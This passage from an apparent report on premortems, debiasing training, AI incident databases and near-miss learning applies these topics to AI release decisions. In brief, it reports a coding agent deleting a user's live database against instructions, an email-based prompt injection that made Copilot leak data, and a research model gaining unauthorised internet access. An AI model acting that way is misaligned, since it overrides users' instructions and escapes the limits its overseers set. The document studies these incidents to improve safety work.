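The exam study by Sanna and Schwarz casts doubt on the common assumption among organisers that more imagined failures are better. The researchers randomly assigned 227 psychology students to list 3 or 12 things that might lead them to do well or badly, or to list nothing. Some students did this 28 days before the exam, some a few minutes before it, and some after getting their grades.

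Four weeks before the exam, students who listed no ways to fail rated their likely success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale. Listing three ways to fail lowered the average to 6.9. Just before the exam, students who listed none gave an average of 7.0, but those who tried to list twelve gave 8.0.

Sanna and Schwarz think the long list backfired because it was hard to write. Students asked for twelve thoughts listed 9.9 on average and found the task much harder than students asked for three.

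The study also has some evidence on accuracy. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing were far too optimistic about when they would finish studying. They averaged 4.4 on the researchers' combined measure of timing, in days, while students questioned just before the exam reported 0.3. Listing three ways to fail made the early predictions much more realistic, lowering the average to 1.1, but listing twelve made no difference, with an average of 4.5.

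If this held for release teams, demanding twelve risks per person in the final week would be one of the worst ways to run a premortem, but the evidence for that is weak. Dividing 227 students among five listing conditions and three dates leaves about 15 in each group, and Munnich and colleagues couldn't reproduce the reductions in overconfidence and unrealistic planning. Their abstract gives no sample size, so it's hard to know how much weight to give that failure. Neither result is solid enough to justify a quota. Still, there is no harm in asking each person for three or four reasons, and ten people could produce thirty or more that way without straining.

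Some organisers also try to make the imagined failure as vivid as possible. *ITK Premortem* (2018), a guide for project teams from the American nonprofit research organisation MITRE, tells participants to describe the failure in "vivid detail" and "extreme language" before they look for causes. Facilitators at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina tell the team that the project ended in lawsuits and dismissals, and went so badly that colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, describes the site's method in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017).

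Vividness may well get people writing, but it may also distort the probabilities they give afterwards. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Sanna and Schwarz built their study on this idea. A dramatic story comes to mind easily, so a team that has spent ten minutes picturing a model taking down a hospital network may rate that event as more likely than it did before, although it has learned nothing new about the model. Yet the detailed version of a story should be rated less likely than the plain one, because each added detail is one more thing that has to be true.

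None of these premortem experiments compared a vivid failure with a plainly stated one, so the size of this effect on a release team is a guess. The direction of the risk is clearer, since vividness would favour failures that make good stories over failures like a wrong setting in a configuration file. A lab that wants both imagination and usable probability estimates could hold the premortem one day and have people make the estimates the next, with the rates of similar past events in front of them.

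### Premortems held for show

Klein, who invented the premortem, thinks that people misuse it. He and two former investors, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, wrote a paper subtitled *The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, which the three discussed in *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the investment podcast Capital Allocators. Given his concern, a team's statement that it held a premortem isn't much of an assurance.

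The nuclear contractors view premortems far more favorably. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at Savannah River. They identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 each, and took around three hours per session. EFCOG reported no significant problems "if performed correctly". That condition makes the finding hard to contradict, because anyone can say that a failed premortem wasn't performed correctly.

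EFCOG measured success by counting risks and timing how quickly teams found them. It didn't check whether projects with premortems ran over budget less often or had fewer accidents. If a lab adopts the same measure, a team can score well by quickly listing many risks, then launching on schedule without acting on any of them. Counting the risks that led to a test, a changed safeguard or a delay would be harder to fake.

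In the same review, project teams followed their premortems by going through the work element by element (design, testing, construction and so on) to look for risks they had missed. Of the 425 risks that ended up in the project registers, the teams found 74% in the premortems and 26% in these later reviews. The proportion of serious risks was about the same in both groups. The premortems came first, when none of the obvious risks had been listed, so the 74% probably overstates how effective they were. For a lab, this is a good argument against replacing threat modelling with a premortem. A team that stops after the half-day session may miss a quarter of the risks it could have found, and nobody knows how many risks both methods missed.

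### Leaks, rivals and written records

A list of reasons why a plan will fail can also endanger the people who wrote it. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the technique for national security planning in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* and say they have used it successfully many times. Miller led an outside team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. In a couple of dozen reviews, the team always learned something new from the premortem.

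But Miller and Rosenblum also did a quick premortem on the premortem and found three ways it could go wrong. Opponents inside the government could use the results to attack the strategy, telling the Secretary that it is obviously flawed because "we found a dozen major problems in no more than an hour". Someone could leak the list to the press or Congress. And participants could use the premortem to water down the plan or delay it in a hopeless attempt to remove every risk.

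People who are told to assume that a plan failed will find a dozen problems in an hour, whatever the plan. The nuclear contractors' lowest count was 11. The number of items is therefore poor evidence against a release, but a normal list could frighten an executive who doesn't know this. Showing the executive the lists from earlier launches, including the ones that went well, would help.

Whether a plan has been watered down too far is harder to judge at an AI lab than in defence planning. Miller and Rosenblum worry that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside, but when the risk falls on outsiders who never agreed to it, a more cautious plan may be what the exercise should produce. Watering down also has the least evidence behind it of the three dangers. The experiments give no sign that premortems make teams too timid. The game developers kept their overcomplicated designs, and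 Gandhi and colleagues found no extra action.

Miller and Rosenblum protected themselves by meeting quietly in a trusted group and keeping no written record. People probably do speak more freely that way. But without a record of the discussion behind a release decision, nobody can check whether the team tested the risk it named, and the next team can't learn from the list. If the failure does happen, the lab can't tell whether it lacked the warning or ignored it. A lab could instead record each risk, the response and the person responsible for that response, but leave out who raised the risk. Colleagues in a small team might still guess, and the document could still leak.

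## Experiments that show people past failures, and AI incident databases

A team that reads about a real failure knows that such a failure is possible, but it still has to work out what caused it and whether the same causes are present in its own product. Researchers have tried to help people do this in two ways. Some teach with a disguised version of a famous disaster, then check whether people reason better. Others show records of AI failures to people designing an AI product. Neither group has yet studied a real release decision.

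### A disguised Challenger launch

In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on an unusually cold morning. The shuttle broke apart soon after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Business schools teach the launch decision through a case called Carter Racing, which presents it as a decision in motor racing.

Each student runs a racing team and must either race, risking an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a large but certain cost. One graph shows the temperatures at which the team's engines failed in earlier races, and looks inconclusive on its own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only students who compare the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in today's cold.

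A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the second graph matters. Suppose the team raced twice in cold weather and twenty times in warm weather, and its engines failed in two races of each kind. They failed in 100% of the cold races and 10% of the warm ones, but anyone who looked only at the failures would see two of each and conclude that temperature makes no difference.

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues used the case to train professional risk analysts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give that evidence too much weight. The researchers recruited 71 analysts at a conference in an unnamed European country, more than half of that country's national risk analysts. These analysts had worked on the government's assessment of dangers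 such as floods, pandemics and terrorism. The researchers also recruited 118 master's students in risk-related programmes.

The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases in decision making and then worked through the Carter Racing case together. They took a written test before and after the training. Some questions asked how to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Many people look for cases where P and Q are both true, but only a case of P without Q can prove the rule wrong. At an AI lab, the rule might be "if the filter is on, the model refuses". A tester with confirmation bias would collect refusals instead of looking for dangerous answers that got through with the filter on.

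Both groups showed less confirmation bias after the training, and the analysts showed less than the students throughout. The bias was still common afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a biased answer to every question, the analysts' lowest average was about 0.35. Most participants also still thought they were less biased than the average person.

The experiment had no untrained control group. Everyone took the training between the two tests, so some or all of the improvement may have come from having seen that type of question an hour earlier. The researchers gave half of each group the tests in the opposite order, which rules out the second test being easier as an explanation, but not practice. They could have measured the effect of practice by having some people take both tests with an unrelated lecture in between. Without that group, the claim in the paper's title is plausible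 but unproven. Only 56 analysts and 116 students completed both tests properly, fewer than the headline numbers. The researchers also didn't check whether the analysts' risk estimates became more accurate.

An earlier experiment did have an untrained group. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) used the Carter Racing case to test students rather than to teach them. Graduate business students in Paris played a detective video game for 80 to 100 minutes. Between episodes, the game explained confirmation bias, gave players feedback on their own mistakes and described professionals' mistakes, such as intelligence analysts' conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The students solved the racing case in a separate class, and nobody told them it was connected to the game.

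Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Sellier and colleagues put the reduction at 29% in the printed version of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, but the figure in the journal's current abstract is 19%, which matches the raw percentages.

Unlike most of the premortem experiments, this study measured a decision. It was not randomised, though. Students picked their own training dates, and more careful students may have signed up earlier. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the difference in their decisions remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for that and for grades. They also compared only the students who trained within a day before or after the case, since those students should be more alike. Half of those who had already trained chose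 to race, against 85.7% of those who hadn't, but that comparison included only 50 students.

The training game also lowered students' confidence in whichever choice they made. That didn't seem to explain why fewer of them raced, so the game probably influenced their decisions in some other way.

*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review, raises the possibility that the students had only learned a "trick", which was to look for evidence against their hypothesis. That trick could still be useful to a safety team. The students' written explanations don't quite fit this account, however. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They may have become less inclined to come up with reasons for what they already wanted to do.

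Both experiments combined past failures with other teaching, so neither can show how much people gain from reading about a disaster alone. Even after training, most of the Paris students chose to race the car in the cold.

### Base rates and comparison classes

The second graph in Carter Racing lets students work out a base rate, the share of similar cases in which something happened. If 4 of a lab's 40 launches led to a serious incident, the base rate for serious incidents is 10%.

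There is good evidence that training that includes base rates makes forecasts more accurate. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, common biases, averaging different estimates and updating on new evidence. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%.

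Unlike nearly everything in the premortem literature, this experiment compared people's probabilities with real outcomes across a hundred or more questions a year. In the first year, another randomly assigned group learned to challenge assumptions and think through best and worst cases, and their scores improved by 11%. Imagining different futures did about as well as the training that included base rates. From the second year, the project taught both together.

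In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used. Forecasts marked as using comparison classes, the groups of similar cases that supply a base rate, were more accurate than the rest. This is only a correlation, since people may turn to base rates on easier questions. Forecasts marked as using postmortems were less accurate, probably because people hold a postmortem after a forecast has gone badly. Similarly, if a lab held failure reviews mostly on troubled projects, comparing launches with and without a review would make the reviews look harmful.

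A base rate depends on the comparison class. In the invented case of the coding agent, the team might find this in the lab's records:

| Comparison class | Launches | Serious incidents | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the lab's launches | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Launches of agents | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Launches of agents with a permission prompt | 3 | 0 | 0% |

All three rates are correct. If, as before, delay is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%, the rate for all launches is exactly at that threshold. The rate for agents is a strong argument for delay, but the rate for agents with a permission prompt seems to give no cause for worry.

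The narrowest class most closely resembles the new launch, but it has only three launches. If the true risk were 37.5%, three launches in a row would still pass without an incident about one time in four. The broadest class has the most data, but much of it may come from chatbots that couldn't delete anything. No formula picks the right class, and an executive eager to launch can easily find a reason to prefer the bottom row. A team can limit this by choosing its classes before anyone counts the incidents and by showing the decision maker more than one.

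The risks of a model with a new kind of ability are harder to estimate, because it has no close comparison class. The team can still ask how often the lab's tests have underestimated a new model, or how often outsiders have broken a safeguard in its first month. These base rates for the lab's own mistakes may apply to new dangers better than base rates for particular harms do.

### Knowing how the story ends

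Another advantage of disguising Challenger as a car race is that students don't know how it ends. Sellier and colleagues dropped 26 people who weren't certain the case was new to them. A release team reading a postmortem already knows the outcome, which changes what the team learns.

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a field with more than 800 papers, illustrates the bias with a voter who in August 2008 gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After the election, the same voter might believe that Obama's chance in August had been at least 80%.

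Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias, and a lab could show all of them after its coding agent deletes a customer's backups. In memory distortion, an engineer who mentioned backups in passing remembers giving a firm warning. In inevitability, the team decides that the agent was bound to delete something eventually. In foreseeability, people believe that they personally saw it coming, or would have. Before the incident, deleting backups was one of fifteen listed risks, and nobody had a good reason to single it out.

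According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias is stronger when people can explain an outcome simply. A surprising outcome comes to seem more inevitable only once they have found an explanation that makes sense of it. People also tend to settle on one cause and neglect other reasonable ones. A postmortem that gives a single root cause is easy to read and act on, but it can make the bias worse. The lab might add a confirmation prompt for deletions and consider the matter closed, although the deadline that made everyone skip the permissions check is still in place.

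What people learn after an event can still be useful. Roese and Vohs distinguish between planning what to do next, where later knowledge helps, and judging what someone should have known at the time, where it misleads. A release team mainly needs that knowledge for planning, but it slips into judging whenever someone says that the last team was careless and this one isn't.

Outcome bias, a related mistake, is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Hindsight bias changes how likely people think the failure was, whereas someone with outcome bias may remember the odds correctly and still condemn the decision because it ended badly. If two labs run the same tests, estimate the same 5% risk and release similar models, but only one has a serious incident, reviewers with outcome bias would call that lab reckless and the other prudent.

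A poor release decision may be more dangerous when the lab gets lucky, because nobody writes a postmortem about a quiet launch and the lab will probably repeat the decision. A lab that reviews only its failures also can't compare them with its successful launches, like someone who sees only one of the two racing graphs.

To reduce hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to think of other causes that could explain the outcome. A lab could also adapt the method psychologists use to measure the bias, which is to give two groups the same facts, tell only one group the outcome, and compare the probabilities the groups assign to it. The lab could give some reviewers the file on an old launch with the outcome removed, and mix in files on launches that went well. If those reviewers miss a warning sign that seems obvious in the postmortem, it wasn't obvious before the launch. Written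 forecasts from before each launch would also help, because people could check them instead of relying on memory.

### What the public databases hold

Most AI failures happen in other organisations' products, so a team that wants to learn from them needs a collection of them. The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

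Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Volunteer editors check the reports and group those about the same event, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which counted 869 incidents from 4,406 media reports in January 2025. The editors can record a new event as a variant of an older incident if its causes and harms are similar (*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). This is useful for a release team because many variants of one incident suggest that an industry keeps making the same mistake.

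The OECD's monitor works from clusters of news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that its definitions also differ from those of the AI Incident Database. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event", which covers both near misses and deaths. The OECD uses "incident" only for events in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm. Users can filter for either.

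Two other collections have more specialised uses. AIAAIC covers controversies as well as incidents, while the Agent Incident Registry covers only failures that involve AI agents and similar systems. Kumar, HN and colleagues (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026) built the registry because the general databases didn't consistently record what an agent had access to, how much it could do on its own or what triggered it.

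| Collection | Where entries come from | What counts | How editors classify entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly of press reports | Alleged harm or near harm | By harm, with optional labels for autonomy and causes |
| OECD monitor | Clusters of news stories | Incidents, with hazards as a separate category | By type and severity of harm, people affected and place |
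| AIAAIC | Public sources, selected by hand | Incidents and controversies | By risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records | Failures, attacks and demonstrations that involve agents | By mechanism, degree of autonomy, who or what acted, and whether harm occurred |

Two of the registry's entries show why the last of those labels matters. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a user's live database, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The month before, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a company's data, but there is no record that this attack harmed any customer. A count that treats both as "incidents" hides the difference between actual data loss and a demonstrated vulnerability.

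The Replit case also closely resembles the invented one in which a coding agent deletes a customer's backups. A team preparing to launch such an agent in 2026 could find that risk by looking it up, without a premortem.

### Why a count is not a rate

It is tempting to take the next step and read off how dangerous agents are from the number of entries. This doesn't work, because the number of reports depends on three things:

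reported incidents = incidents per use × number of uses × share of incidents that someone reports

Suppose one agent has 20 reported incidents in ten million uses and another has 5 in one million. The first has 2 reports per million uses and the second has 5, so the second looks more dangerous, at least if people are equally likely to report failures of both. A public database doesn't show how often people used each agent or what share of failures they reported, so a reader can't do this calculation.

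The same problem affects trends. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 346 AIAAIC incidents from the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 from the next 20 months, more than four times as many per month. AI may have become more dangerous over that time, but the count would also quadruple if use and the share of incidents reported both doubled, with no change in the risk per use. Part of the increase may also come from how Tang and colleagues collected the two batches.

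Percentages within a database are no more reliable. In the Agent Incident Registry, 184 of 487 records (38%) involve real harm, but Kumar and colleagues show that this figure mostly reflects how events came to light. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in real use or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws. If researchers added more demonstrations and reports, the percentage would fall without any reduction in harm.

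A single source that supplies many records can also change the results. Kumar and colleagues looked separately at 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24% of these involved real harm. When they left out the 75 records from one website, the figure rose to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it was 40%. They also found real harm in 54% of records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants, but they warn against treating this difference as an effect of autonomy, because the records about autonomous systems contain more real-world failures and fewer laboratory demonstrations.

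*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that people report so few AI harms that a database's count, even with some double counting, is probably a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. A release team can still use such a database to establish that a failure has happened before and roughly how bad it was.

The records are more useful for checking whether a lab's tests cover the right failures, which doesn't require knowing failure rates. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. An attacker triggers the failure in every InjecAgent test, but the registry has 92 failures with no attacker, like the one at Replit. An agent could therefore pass all the tests and still delete a customer's database during normal use.

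### Failures that no journalist sees

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, looked up the sources for about 450 of the database's incidents. Most were general news outlets such as the New York Times and the BBC, or technology publications such as Wired, but some were blogs and social media posts. The researchers also found links that had been waiting one to two years for an editor's attention.

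Journalists write about what they can find out, and they prefer what their readers will find interesting. A car crash has witnesses, but when an agent gets around its restrictions during an internal test, there may be no witnesses outside the company, which has reasons to keep quiet. The near miss at OpenAI in September 2026, when a research model got limited internet access, happened entirely inside the company, so outsiders could learn of it only because someone there disclosed it.

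These are the failures a frontier lab most needs to know about, since they involve the newest models and often happen before any public launch. A press-based database is therefore weakest on the dangers METR raised in its argument about internal deployment. Legal reporting requirements may make some of these failures public, and a lab can search its own records for the rest. Until then, a team learns very little from finding no failures like its own in a public database.

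### Showing the records to people who build AI

Feffer and colleagues also tested whether the AI Incident Database changes how people think. Companies repeat each other's mistakes. For example, Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled Black men in videos as primates six years later. The researchers suspected that this happens because developers don't know about earlier failures.

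Researchers built an 80-minute class around an AI incident database for a graduate course on AI and society. Each student browsed ten incidents and chose one to analyse. Then teams of four looked for a failure that wasn't in the database and submitted it. Thirty students filled in questionnaires before and after the class. Two thirds said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value in deploying AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

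The class had no control group, and some of the researchers were also the students' teachers, so students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. More importantly, nobody asked the students to assess a product, so the study can't show whether they became better at spotting risks.

The change in priorities may not be a good sign. Feffer and colleagues think it came partly from the large number of self-driving car accidents in the database. If so, the students were using the availability heuristic, and their view of what matters in AI reflected what journalists had chosen to cover. A release team that browses the same records could also end up focusing on the failures that made the news.

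After reading the incidents, one student offered a different explanation for repeated failures. The student suspected that many engineers had known about the risks and done nothing until the media took an interest. Google's mistake was famous, so it's hard to believe that nobody at Meta had heard of it. Where the student is right, a better database won't help much.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger test with Farsight, a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts. As they work, it finds news stories in the AI Incident Database whose text resembles their prompt. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it would affect and what harm it could do.

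Wang and colleagues recruited 42 Google employees, mostly software engineers and product managers, and randomly assigned them to use Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide to thinking about harms. Participants first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help, then used their assigned tool on a different application. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help, so the researchers could see whether they had learned anything lasting.

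People who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on average than they had at the start, and those with the simpler version listed 3.00 more. People who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. Each group had only 14 people, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the gap between the written guide and the other two is large. Participants also began to think more about the application's users and less about technical faults.

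It is unclear whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters scored them for likelihood and severity and found no significant change in either. But the raters hardly agreed with each other, reaching 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores that noisy could easily hide an improvement or a decline. Farsight, like the 1989 research on prospective hindsight, therefore produced a longer list of unknown quality.

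The experiment can't show how much the past incidents contributed, either, because participants saw them alongside harms that the language model had made up. Two findings hint that the incidents contributed little. Ten Google employees who rated early design ideas for the tool gave related incidents 3.3 out of 5 for helpfulness and AI-generated use cases 4.1. In the main experiment, participants working on a filter for toxic comments often saw a report about bias in software that detects the emotional tone of a text. Some immediately asked whether their filter had the same bias, but others ignored the report.

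### Deciding whether an old failure applies

Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, a successor to Farsight, to address that difference in reactions. Farsight matches incidents by the similarity of their wording, which can miss more important similarities. RiskLens also compares features such as the type of technology, the field of use, the scale and the users. For a digital wallet, it recommended an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The products are otherwise very different, but both hold information that their users want to keep private. Matching by wording alone had returned a dispute about how Adobe trained an image generator.

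GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the RiskLens recommendation above the simpler method's in 86.2% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because Tang and colleagues had trained RiskLens on relevance scores that GPT-4o also produced. Somewhat reassuringly, they agreed with 86% of the 50 GPT-4o judgments they checked against their own.

They then asked 21 graduate students and researchers to draw up a plan for assessing the risks of an AI product, use RiskLens, and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and confidence. There was no control group, and people who have just spent an hour revising a plan will usually think it is better.

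Their higher confidence was in their risk assessment, not in the product, so it doesn't contradict the premortem experiments, in which confidence in a plan fell. But it deserves some suspicion, because a team can become surer of its safety review without improving it. One participant said the incident reports made a decision "feel more defensible" than the gut feeling it had replaced, which an executive may well value even if the decision is no better.

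The most useful result came from the participants' objections. One pointed out that a privacy failure might not apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent. Others wanted to know which laws applied, who was vulnerable and what safeguards were in place. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response, and suggest asking what conditions allowed the past failure, whether the new product shares them, and what would prevent a similar result. For the Replit incident, a release team could test in an afternoon whether its own agent can write to live data and whether anything other than an instruction stops it.

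None of these studies measured whether people who consulted past incidents made better decisions or had fewer failures. Researchers could come closer to measuring this by copying the torpedo experiment, in which the original planners had missed risks that the judges already knew about. They could choose AI products that later failed, give some teams only the incident records that existed before each launch, have other teams do a premortem instead, and count how many teams in each group named the failure that later happened.

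## Field studies of failure review in spaceflight, medicine and aviation

Rocket operators, airlines and hospitals keep long records of what went wrong and when. Researchers can use these records to check whether an organisation has fewer failures after studying earlier ones, the fourth effect, which the experiments almost never measured. But researchers can't assign disasters at random. After a bad one, an organisation may get an investigation, new managers, extra money and a long pause all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

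### Rocket launches after a failure

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft into orbit. Launches suit this research because they fail fairly often and everyone can see when they do. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 (about 9%) failed. Madsen and Desai used a statistical model to estimate how an organisation's chance of failing at its next launch depended on its earlier successes and failures.

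Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail than those that had not. Organisations seemed to learn little from past successes. According to the model's estimates, organisations kept 89% of what they learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they learned from successes. If those rates stay constant, the figures after two years are 79% and 12%.

The percentages describe how quickly an old failure stops predicting better results. Nobody tested what the engineers remembered, so anything that temporarily improved results after a failure would count as "knowledge".

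Madsen and Desai's main illustration is two space shuttle flights that had the same fault but drew different responses from NASA because of how they ended. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes how a piece of insulating foam came off during the launch of Atlantis in 2002 and damaged a booster rocket. The mission went fine, and NASA hardly looked into the foam loss. In January 2003 foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which later broke up on its way home, killing all seven people on board. This time NASA suspended shuttle flights, and investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

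The Columbia case also shows why the launch study can't establish whether reviews work. Madsen and Desai counted failures rather than reviews, and they had no comparison group of organisations that failed and never investigated why. The later improvement might therefore have come from the suspended flights or from new money after the accident. Some organisations may also have stopped launching after a run of failures, which would leave the more capable ones in the data.

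### Random data that seem to learn

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a methods paper in a strategy journal, reports a more basic problem with this research, which is that the usual statistical model finds learning even in random data. The model predicts each result from the number of past successes and the number of past failures. The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used it.

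Suppose, for example, that a company's rockets fail purely by chance, and its first ten launches are four successes, a failure, four more successes and another failure. Grouping the launches by the number of earlier failures puts launches one to five in the first group and six to ten in the second. In each group, the only failure comes last, when the company has the most successes behind it. This always happens because each failure ends one group and the next launch starts another. In the model, successes therefore appear to lead to failure. A new run of successes also begins each time the failure total goes up, so failures appear to protect the company.

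The researchers generated 1,000 sets of random data, each with 1,000 events and a 1% chance of failure per event. The model usually produced a statistically significant learning effect, although there was nothing to learn. They then applied it to real records of American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. The surgeons' apparent learning from failure was about half as large as that in comparable random data.

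They used a method that avoids the problem to test whether a death made the next transplant at the same centre safer. Records of more than 111,000 transplants from 1989 to 2011 showed no such improvement. If anything, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was higher, by 0.74 percentage points on a base of about 1.1%, with a wide margin of error. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants made no difference.

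The 89% and 34% figures deserve much less trust than they usually get, because the model produces nearly the same pattern, with learning from failure but not from success, by chance alone. The launch study could still be right. According to the paper, extra controls or changes to the model may weaken the problem, and Madsen and Desai did let old experience fade in theirs.

The transplant test also has a weakness, because it can miss slow improvements. Centres averaged just under nine days between transplants, so ten transplants take about three months. The test would therefore show no learning at a hospital that spent half a year investigating a death and retraining its staff.

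In *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) put the failure rate for orbital launches at more than 5% and say that it hasn't significantly improved in fifty years. This suggests that the launch industry may not learn well from failure, but individual companies could be improving while newcomers with untried rockets keep the average up. An AI lab in some ways resembles both the established companies and the newcomers, because it has years of experience but releases something new every few months.

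### Lucky escapes

Most of the events a lab can learn from are near misses, and the evidence on how people respond to them is discouraging. In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) gave all participants the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley think this happens because people count near misses as successes.

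Some of that reaction could be reasonable, since the lack of a disaster is evidence too. Suppose an AI model can get onto the internet only if two barriers both fail. The team thinks the first has a 1% chance of failing. It thinks the second is equally likely to be good (a 1% chance of failing) or poor (a 50% chance), which averages to 25.5%. The chance that both fail is then about 0.26%.

One day the first barrier fails and the second holds. The team should now lower its estimate of the second barrier's chance of failing slightly, to about 17%, because good barriers hold more often than poor ones. But the first barrier is evidently worse than anyone thought. If the team now gives it a 10% chance of failing, the overall risk is about 1.7%, nearly seven times the original estimate. Someone who remembers only that no harm was done will miss this increase, because they overlook the first barrier's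 failure.

NASA seems to have come to see foam strikes as more of a maintenance matter each time a shuttle came home safely. According to Spaceflight Now's *20 years after Columbia disaster, lessons learned still in sharp focus*, the accident board concluded that the real problem was the agency's failure to deal with earlier debris strikes.

Even airlines, which pay close attention to near misses, learn from them selectively. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied American commercial carriers, which by then had only 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Airlines improved safety after their own and other airlines' accidents. After near misses, they did so only when the signs of serious danger were obvious, as The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports.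 Madsen worried that near misses that look harmless "might be slipping through the cracks".

Regulation could explain these findings instead. After a crash, the authorities may order every airline to make the same change, which would look like airlines learning from each other. An airline that has just had an unusually bad year will also tend to have a better one next, whatever it does. Neither explains very well why the type of near miss mattered, but regulators may also respond mainly to the frightening ones, in which case regulation could explain that too.

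Tinsley later wrote that organisations sometimes ignore near misses because of bad leadership, but that more basic psychology also plays a part. If so, a lab can't solve the problem just by hiring careful people. OpenAI reacted strongly when a research model got limited internet access in September 2026, but that event was plainly alarming. The airline study suggests that less alarming near misses are the ones to worry about. For example, an agent might try a forbidden command, get an error message and move on, and an engineer might reasonably note that the permissions worked.

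A lab could adapt the premortem to near misses. Reviewers would assume that the last barrier had also failed, then write down what would have happened next and why. This would make them consider the barrier that did fail. The idea is untested, but it would take perhaps half an hour and, unlike an ordinary premortem, it starts from a real event.

### Debriefs

The most favourable evidence comes from debriefs, also called after-action reviews, in which people go over something they have just done and work out what to do differently. The US Army has held them for decades. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. The average session took 18 minutes.

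Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement. An effect of 0.67 standard deviations puts the average debriefed team ahead of about 75% of the teams in the comparison group, which is 25 percentage points more than the 50% it would have been ahead of without debriefs. All the percentages in their tables fit this conversion. The figure doesn't mean that people scored 25% more points or made 25% fewer mistakes.

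The effect falls to 0.54 without the three largest results. Studies that relied on people's ratings found an average effect of 1.07, compared with 0.58 for those with objective measures such as simulator scores. Many studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random, so better teams may have been more likely to hold them. Even the lower figures would be a very good result for an 18-minute debrief.

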